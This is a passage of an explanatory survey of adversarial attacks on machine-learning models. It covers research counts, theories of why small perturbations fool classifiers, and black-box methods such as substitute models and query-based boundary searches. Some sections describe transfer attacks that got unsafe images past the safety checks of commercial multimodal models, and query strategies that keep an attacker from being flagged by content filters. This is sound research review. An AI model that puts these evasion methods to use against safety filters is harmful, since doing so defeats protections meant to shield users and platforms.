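Waseda University selects papers for its continuation of Carlini's list using logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the toy fraud detector, with words as the features. The software was trained on Carlini's list and estimates the probability that each new paper belongs there. The continuation includes every paper that scores 40% or more. Among papers held back from training, one that was on Carlini's list would score higher than a randomly chosen paper that wasn't 99.8% of the time.

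Even a small error rate can add many false entries, because irrelevant papers far outnumber relevant ones. If the software wrongly accepted 0.5% of 10,000 irrelevant papers in a month, it would add 50 false entries to a list of about 240. Some errors are easy to spot. For example, the August 2026 list includes a paper, scored at 73%, on using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an old method of attacking databases.

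Keyword searches can be even broader. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) covers automated methods of testing AI systems by attacking them. Its search terms included "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", but also "profanity" and "hate speech detection", which bring in papers on moderating what people write online. Its count grew in earlier years, then fell to 1,352 publications in 2025. Because the search terms are so broad, the fall is weak evidence that researchers were losing interest in attacks.

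### More attacks than defences?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers put too much of their effort into attacks. Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and privacy as attack or defence by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of the 21 surveys in a second sample, and the average was 2.15 to 1.

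The first ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another covers certified robustness, meaning proofs that a perturbation below a given size can't change a model's output, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Dropping the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, while dropping only the one on certified robustness raises it to 1.9. Attack papers still outnumber defence papers when both reviews are dropped, at a ratio of 1.5.

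Some of the labels are debatable. Zhang counts tools that hide people from face recognition as attacks because they defeat a model, but the people using them would probably say they are defending themselves.

In Zhang's sample, attack and defence papers were about equally common until 2015. Attack papers were more common from about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Both kinds appear to decline after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to citation lag. Systematic reviews take time to write and publish, so a review from 2024 can cite little work from that year. The Waseda list supports this explanation, since researchers posted thousands of papers in 2025 and 2026.

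The balance between attack and defence papers also varies by venue. Security conferences and journals account for 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. AI venues are nearly balanced, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. Among these, the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while computer vision conferences published far more attack papers, by a ratio of 17 to 1 at ECCV.

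A more direct count suggests that the figure of 17 is misleading. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers published over three years at six leading machine learning and vision venues. Defence was the main subject of about 74% of the papers at machine learning venues and 40% at vision venues. This difference is in the same direction as the one Zhang found, but even the vision venues had at most 1.5 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang's evidence for an imbalance is therefore strongest for security venues and much weaker for the field as a whole.

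Research on some topics does deal more with attacks than with defences. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers more than 80 papers. About 65% of them deal with attacks and 46% with defences, including 11% that deal with both.

Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and keep the model fast and accurate. Each new model gives attackers another target. Attacks can also require fewer resources than defences. Researchers can extract a neural network's details in a laboratory by measuring physical signals from a chip with fairly accessible equipment, while preventing this may require a new chip design.

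Companies may also have unpublished defences. The Observatory's figures only weakly support this idea, because they show only that companies publish little on either attacks or defences. Microsoft has the most articles of any company, with 140, or about 0.4% of the total.

One of the two main objections Zhang considers is that researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for new topics, but replies that the gap widened as the field matured, and that researchers have already documented threats such as adversarial examples thoroughly. This reply is only partly convincing, because the systems under attack kept changing. A researcher who knew every attack on image classifiers in 2021 would still have known little about attacks on an agent with an email account.

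The other objection is that the world needs usable defences more than papers about them. Many published defences are too slow, too expensive or too damaging to accuracy for a real product. Zhang largely agrees, and wants support for engineering and maintenance as well as research. But a defence that stays inside one company does little for anyone else, and outsiders can't check whether it works.

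### From images to language models and agents

Attack research focused mainly on images in the decade after Szegedy and colleagues' work. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* reports that in 2021 most work on adversarial attacks and defences still tested vision models, even at general machine learning venues. Language models then became new targets. Zhang cites a review that describes a surge of work on membership inference (working out whether a model's training data included a particular text) after the release of the GPT models. The review warns that many of these papers used weak or flawed tests.

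By August 2026 the Waseda University list had papers on jailbreaks, poisoned documents for retrieval-augmented generation, and agents that operate a phone or trade shares. One paper is about hijacking a robot by showing it instructions on a piece of paper. Image attacks were still common, and many scored above 90%.

The list probably undercounts the newer work, because its software searches for papers that resemble older ones. Of the August titles that mention agents, only two scored 80% or more, and at least nine scored lower. The list leaves out any paper that scores below 40%, even if it is relevant.

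Models like the bank's fraud detector have received much less attention. They work on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as payment records. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found only 53 papers that introduced or applied attacks on such models. The number grew from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, possibly because researchers had moved on to generative AI. In March 2025, however, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that most industrial uses of AI still involved predictive models, which include fraud detectors.

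## Why can a small change to an input mislead a trained model?

An image classifier computes its score from thousands of pixel values. An attacker can change every pixel slightly, each in the direction that pushes the score the wrong way, and the effects add up to a large change in the score even though no pixel changes enough for a person to notice. Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about why training produces models that are so sensitive to such changes, and no single explanation covers all the experiments.

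### Many small pushes in one direction

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier like the toy fraud detector. With n inputs, its score is:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε (epsilon). To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then raises the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight:

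change in z = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Computers usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The change to each input raises the score by only 0.0003, but together the changes raise it by 0.96. If the original score was −0.5, the probability rises from 38% to 61% and the classifier changes its answer.

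Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If the attacker tosses a coin for each input value to decide whether to add or subtract ε, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change moves the score 55 times as far. To match that, random noise would typically need an ε larger than the whole range from black to white, so a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still be misled by an attacker.

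The toy fraud detector has only two inputs, so small changes have little chance to add up. But a model's vulnerability depends on the sum of its weights' sizes compared with the scores of ordinary images, not on the number of inputs alone. Suppose someone enlarges the image so that each pixel becomes four identical pixels, and divides every weight by four. The model now has 12,288 inputs, but the same ε moves the score by 0.96, as before.

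Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst-case change at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That ε is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people could still read them easily.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

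A neural network has many layers, so an attacker can't read the effect of each pixel from a single list of weights. But the attacker can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, rather than each weight as in training, using the same software and about as much computing as one training step.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

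Here x is the original image, L is the loss for the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the same change as the derivation above for a linear classifier, but it is an approximation for a neural network because the slopes change as the pixel values change.

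A well-known example, described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified the original correctly. It labelled the picture "gibbon" after a change with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person.

The method also worked on whole test sets. At ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker can instead lower the loss for the desired label, which changes the plus sign in the formula to a minus.

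### Projected gradient descent

A single large step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction if the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of whether a network resists attack.

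The attacker first sets a size limit. The most common one, the L∞ limit, allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. Another, the L2 limit, squares all the changes, adds them up, and caps the square root of the total. It allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely move. With an L∞ limit, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
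2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone beyond the limit, or outside the valid range of brightness, to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and perhaps try again from another random point.

The "projection" is step 4. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the step is 2 and the limit is 8, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start is 103 and the slope stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next value is 106. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range.

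The extra steps matter most against networks trained to resist attacks. One such network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of small colour photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method and to 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. On handwritten digits, a similar network got 95.6% right against the one-step attack and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starts.

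No finite search can prove that it has found the worst possible change. But Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the runs ended at very different perturbations with similar final losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find anything much worse than PGD does.

### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and small changes to each pixel then add up much as they do in a linear classifier. Some researchers had earlier suspected that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause, because it might leave tiny pockets of wrong answers between the training images.

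Several results support this explanation. When an image of a digit was changed steadily in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, the network's scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines. The network gave wrong answers over a wide range of these changes, not just at a few isolated points. A simple linear classifier also often made the same mistakes as a deep network. Among altered digits that both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

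A radial basis function network, which is very nonlinear, responds strongly only to inputs near a learned reference point. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence when wrong was 1.2%. This fits the linear explanation, since a model that responds weakly far from its reference points can't build up high confidence there. However, such models are hard to train on difficult tasks.

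Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which would disappear in an average. They averaged twelve networks trained from different random starting weights, and an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate.

Local linearity doesn't explain why PGD outperforms single-step attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that if the loss rose in a straight line within the size limit, one step would work as well as many. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient. Local linearity is a better explanation for very small changes, where the slopes have little room to vary.

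Near-linearity also doesn't explain why training produces such vulnerable weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on altered digits as well as ordinary ones, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Nearly linear parts therefore make an attack easy to calculate, but a network with such parts doesn't have to be this sensitive.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

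*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models are sensitive to small changes because they learn patterns that do help predict the correct label. Training rewards only accuracy, so if a faint texture reliably predicts "cat", a model will use it, whether or not a person can see it.

They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the input. The features that matter here are useful but not robustly useful. Suppose a faint pattern averages +0.02 in cat pictures and −0.02 in dog pictures, and rarely strays more than 0.01 from those averages. It separates the two almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can reverse its sign.

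Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by relabelling images. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then made a small adversarial change to each training photograph so that the network assigned it to a chosen category other than its own, and relabelled the photograph with that category. They chose the target categories at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling every cat as a "deer" and every deer as a "dog".

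To a person, the new collection looks like the old photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a fresh network on it, then tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a version of ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, that has only a few broad categories.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
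|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because every recognisable cat in the training images was labelled "deer", yet the network often classified ordinary cats correctly. It must have learned to do this from the faint changes that the attack had added to images of other animals, and those changes must resemble something in real cat pictures.

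*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers a partial alternative explanation, which is that the attack might also add faint traces of features that people use. When the target labels were random, these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They can't easily explain the result when a fixed rule set the target labels, because the features people use are then strongly associated with the wrong label.

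Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious objection by building adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The method runs PGD against one network while requiring ten others to keep giving the correct answer. The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images and the fixed rule, the new network's accuracy on correct labels was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD.

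In a comment published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They said they had never claimed that useful features cause every adversarial example, only that fixing bugs won't remove those that come from useful features. The experiments support this claim, which is weaker than the one in their title. Nakkiran also complained that every collection of data has non-robust features under their formal definition, so the definition doesn't capture what is special about photographs. This criticism of the theory is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the relabelling result.

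Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common the two kinds are. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Then they attacked an ordinary network and ran the altered images through four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights. They counted a change as a bug in the attacked network if it barely moved the four networks' average output. If it moved the average a lot, they concluded that it had altered a pattern all the networks use.

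The mix of bugs and useful patterns depended on how large a change was allowed. With the loosest cut-off, bugs made up 64.3% of the successful attacks at ε = 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to need a smaller change, but PGD tends to use useful patterns once the limit is large enough to alter them. Nakkiran found plenty of bugs by searching for them, so the last figure doesn't mean that they are rare at 8/255.

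Bugs were also more fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to both kinds of image. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of images made by a version of Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one. A training method that favours weights whose neighbours also work well greatly reduced the share of bugs but left useful patterns as easy to alter as before. This suggests the two weaknesses need separate remedies.

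### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations start from the shape of the space of possible images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. In a space with so many dimensions, a region that contains only a small fraction of the points can lie very close to almost all the others. The inputs a model gets wrong may form such a region, so a small change to most of the inputs it gets right could produce a wrong answer.

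The number of dimensions can't fully explain why networks are misled, because every network that classifies the same photographs works in the same space, and some are much harder to fool than others. Salvatore and colleagues therefore measured a property that differs between networks. For each category, they estimated in how many independent directions images vary within the set that a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident.

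The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a category varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs in a category varied in about 10 by the same measure. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore look like noise to a person. These images fill so much of the space of possible images that a photograph of a truck is never far from one.

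The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets are harder to fool, and this held across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the number of directions fell to around 250. For the categories with the fewest directions, some samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer. The sets were also further from an arbitrary starting image, as a simple geometrical model had predicted.

However, the measurement may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool, which is what it is supposed to explain. The samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, tiny adjustments make it confident, so the samples keep nearly all of that variation and the number is high. The theory also does little to explain why an attack on one network often works on another, or why a new network can learn to recognise real cats from adversarial changes.

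### Too little training data

Learning to resist attacks may take more examples than learning to be accurate. Salvatore and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clusters of data in *d* dimensions, the extra data needed for robustness grows at least as fast as the square root of *d*. In practice, adding artificial images from a generative model to the training data has helped produce some of the most robust networks.

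Nakkiran built an example in which limited data causes the whole problem. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of just 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Memorising the mislabelled images made the first network vulnerable because it forced the network's answer to change sharply between very similar inputs.

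Real networks memorise some errors, but memorisation can't explain the relabelling experiment, because the changes there carried information that worked on new photographs. More data doesn't remove the problem under ordinary training. CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions, is also vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images matching "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, about as many as for the set matching a string of random letters.

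### Features that share directions

The newest explanation comes from research into how networks store information. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers think of a feature such as "furry" or "has wheels" as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to store many more features than they have numbers by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

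Overlap causes interference. When a network reads off the strength of one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (overlap between i and j)

Here *a* is the strength of a feature. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary image might contain two of them at full strength, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as a real cat would. The sum works the same way as in the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

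Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. When most features were absent from most inputs, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features and roughly halved the interference.

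Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate a layer's activity into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust classifiers more accurately, as expected if those classifiers' features overlap less. In the last group of layers, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, but images from the fast gradient sign method, another attack, activated only about 2% more. They accept that other causes may contribute.

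Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input is evidence for one category, and the right answer is the category with the most evidence. They forced a simple network to represent the evidence for up to 90 categories with a third as many numbers. They calculated the best possible attack in advance from the overlaps between categories, and PGD found almost the same one, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When the network had as many numbers as categories, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed.

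That last result is limited because the researchers used a formula to recalculate the right answer after every change. A network that adds up the evidence without interference is then guaranteed to be correct. There is no such formula for photographs.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two numbers to represent CIFAR-10's ten categories, the overlaps between categories predicted how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation dropped to 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so overlap between the final categories explains little about attacks on a network with enough room for them. The correlation returned when strong pressure to keep the weights small made a wide network use only a few of its dimensions.

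Overlap in earlier layers might still matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the experiment on image classifiers measured interference at the output and did not recover the features in intermediate layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

These explanations can all be true of the same network, which can learn a faint but useful pattern, store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other patterns, and respond to it almost linearly. The evidence for useful patterns is the strongest, because the relabelling experiment used real photographs and other researchers have reproduced it. Superposition gives the most precise predictions, but mainly in networks that researchers built to have it.

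### What changes for text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes and has to replace, add or delete whole tokens. Some inputs to the fraud detector are also discrete. A merchant is either abroad or not, and an amount has to be a whole number of cents.

Gradients still help when the input is text. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can calculate how small changes to that list would affect the loss. However, the ideal new list almost never matches a real token. Attackers therefore use the gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, run the model on a batch of the most promising ones, keep the best, and repeat. They have to test the candidates because swapping a token changes the list by a large amount, and gradients may predict the effect of such a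 change poorly.

An attacker cannot try every possible input to a language model. Stevinson and colleagues report that the open model Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, which means over 10¹⁰² possible sequences of 20 tokens. But an attacker needs only one that works. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that, for any given next word, enormous numbers of meaningless sequences would make a model predict it with high confidence. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli, who used the activity inside language models to find text that made the models award better grades.

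A small change is also harder to define in text. An attacker can limit the number of edits, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while replacing half the words with synonyms may preserve it. Readers can usually see the edits, unlike the changes to the panda image, but many attackers don't need to hide them. Some skip the search for edits and write instructions in plain language for the model to follow. If a language model also accepts images, attackers can change pixels instead.

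### Do the same changes affect people?

People can usually name the object in an adversarial photograph correctly, but the changes do affect them slightly. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They made changes that fooled several networks at once, then showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on these images than on ones with the same change turned upside down, which shows that the change did more than make the pictures harder to see. The changes were fairly large, at up to 32 steps on the scale of 255, and the viewing time was deliberately short.

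Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, of a vase for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the researchers had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This effect is much weaker than the one on networks. The participants had to pick one of the two pictures, and a slight preference for one doesn't show that anyone mistook the vase for a cat.

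Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much larger effect in 2023. Small changes made with ordinary networks barely affected what people reported seeing, but changes of the same overall size made with attack-resistant networks often led people to name a different category. Small, well-chosen changes can therefore mislead people too. People seem to be sensitive to different changes from ordinary networks, and attack-resistant networks are a better guide to which ones.

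## How do attackers succeed without seeing inside the model?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can't calculate the slopes that projected gradient descent needs. Instead, the attacker can build the adversarial example on a different model, whose weights they know, and hope that it also fools the target. They can also send the target many slightly different inputs and use its answers to work out which changes help. Both methods work well on models that take digital files. They are much less reliable against cars, where the attack has to work through a camera, at changing distances and despite the rest of the car's software.

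### Practising on a substitute

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model other than the one the attacker built it on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer against models hosted by three companies. Their attacker can only submit an image and read the label, and has no large set of training data. The attacker therefore uses the target to label training data for a substitute:

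1. Collect a few plausible inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that changes the substitute's score for that label fastest.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 matters most because substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. The new images vary along the directions in which the substitute's answer is changing, so their labels help show where the target's boundary between two digits lies. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

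One target, a network at the online service MetaMind, classified 95% of digits correctly. A substitute whose training started from 150 images classified only 81% correctly. Even so, when Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute with ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. The rate was 78.72% when the substitute's training started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Against models at Amazon and Google, they used logistic regression as the substitute and made 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

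These were fairly easy targets, since an ε of 0.3 is large and digits are simple images. Papernot and colleagues say the substitute's design has little effect, but in their comparison of nine designs, success ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best design was a copy of the target's.

They attribute transfer to similarities between the two models' decision boundaries and gradients. Some of that similarity probably comes from the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, since networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns. Attacks can also transfer between different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could both stand in for every type of model tested except decision trees.

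### Commercial models that read images

An attacker may not need to query the target model if a public model resembles it closely enough. Language models that also accept images, called multimodal models, usually first convert an image into lists of numbers, as do public models such as CLIP. The attacker chooses a source image and a target image, then alters the source until several public models produce similar numbers for both.

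*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such images on three versions of CLIP and tested them on ten commercial models. With changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. Two attacks published in 2025 succeeded 2.1% and 0.6% of the time in the same test, so images built on one model do not reliably fool others. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested another attack on five newer models in August 2026. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

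Both studies defined success loosely. A language model compared the victim model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and a similarity score of about half the maximum counted as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.9 to a similar attack, which then succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time on commercial models. Success also depends on how much the image is changed. Nie and colleagues' success rate on six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the size of the change was halved from 16/255 to 8/255.

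But an attacker who only wants to get an image past a filter doesn't need an exact description. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images and asked two models whether each image was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% of the originals and 1.0% of the altered versions. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%. In a separate test of image descriptions, more reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

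### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some services return a score with each answer, such as the probability of each label. An attacker can then estimate the slope for one pixel value by raising it slightly, querying the model, lowering it by the same amount, *h*, and querying again:

slope ≈ (score with the value raised − score with it lowered) / 2h

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 6,144 queries for one step of an attack. Twenty steps would take 122,880.

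Practical methods save queries by not measuring each pixel separately. Nie and colleagues list several, including NES and Square Attack. NES changes all the pixels at once in a random direction, measures the effect on the score, and combines the results from many directions into an estimate of the gradient. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack, without estimating a gradient.

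### Searching along the boundary from labels

Many systems reveal only their decision. The thief with the stolen card, for example, learns only whether the bank approved a payment. Suppose the thief knows that $300 abroad passes and $600 doesn't, and keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining range. The bank blocks $450, approves $375, blocks $412.50 and approves $393.75. After four attempts, the thief knows that the limit is between about $394 and $413.

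Attacks on images search for the boundary where the model's label changes, in thousands of dimensions. The attacker starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, and repeatedly halves the gap between the two to find a point on the boundary. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original. The HopSkipJump attack nudges the boundary image in many random directions, checks which side of the boundary each new image falls on, and uses the results to estimate the gradient. RayS moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, then tries reversing the direction for one rectangle of pixels at a time.

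The first attack of this type, the Boundary Attack, originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). The paper compares it with later attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the median number of queries per image needed to reduce the typical change to an L2 distance of 10 or an L∞ distance of 8/255.

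| Attack | Measure of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 |

A query attack needs a new set of queries for every image. Papernot and colleagues' substitute model took 800 to 6,400 queries to train, but could then produce any number of adversarial examples. The advantage of a query attack is that the attacker knows when it has worked.

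### Why some queries cost more than others

A flagged query is one that the target recognises as whatever the attacker is trying to hide. Debenedetti and colleagues object that earlier researchers counted every query equally. Someone who uploads a harmless photograph to a social network risks nothing, but uploading a banned one can get the account suspended. They therefore calculate the cost of an attack as:

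cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

At least half the queries in every measured attack were flagged. The thief has the same problem, because the bank blocked two of the four test payments and might well have cancelled the card after the first.

A more careful thief would start at $320 and go up in steps of $20. The bank approves everything up to $400 and blocks $420. This takes six payments instead of four, but only one is blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues built this kind of search into existing attacks. Their version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8/255, less than half as many as the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff was much worse for HopSkipJump under the L2 measure, where flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

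They also attacked a commercial filter for sexual images. The careful version of RayS used 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original, to reach a typical change of 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice. Real services accept only whole-number pixel values, which probably made the attack harder because it couldn't measure very small improvements.

Even 79 flags may be too many. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that the careful attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues suggest, but the thief would need another stolen card for each new account.

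The objection is weaker if the target uses a filter that anyone can buy. The service that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked expects customers to send it sexual images, so it charges no more for a flagged query than for any other. An attacker could refine an image there on a paid account and upload only the final version to the website that uses the filter.

### Making an attack survive a camera

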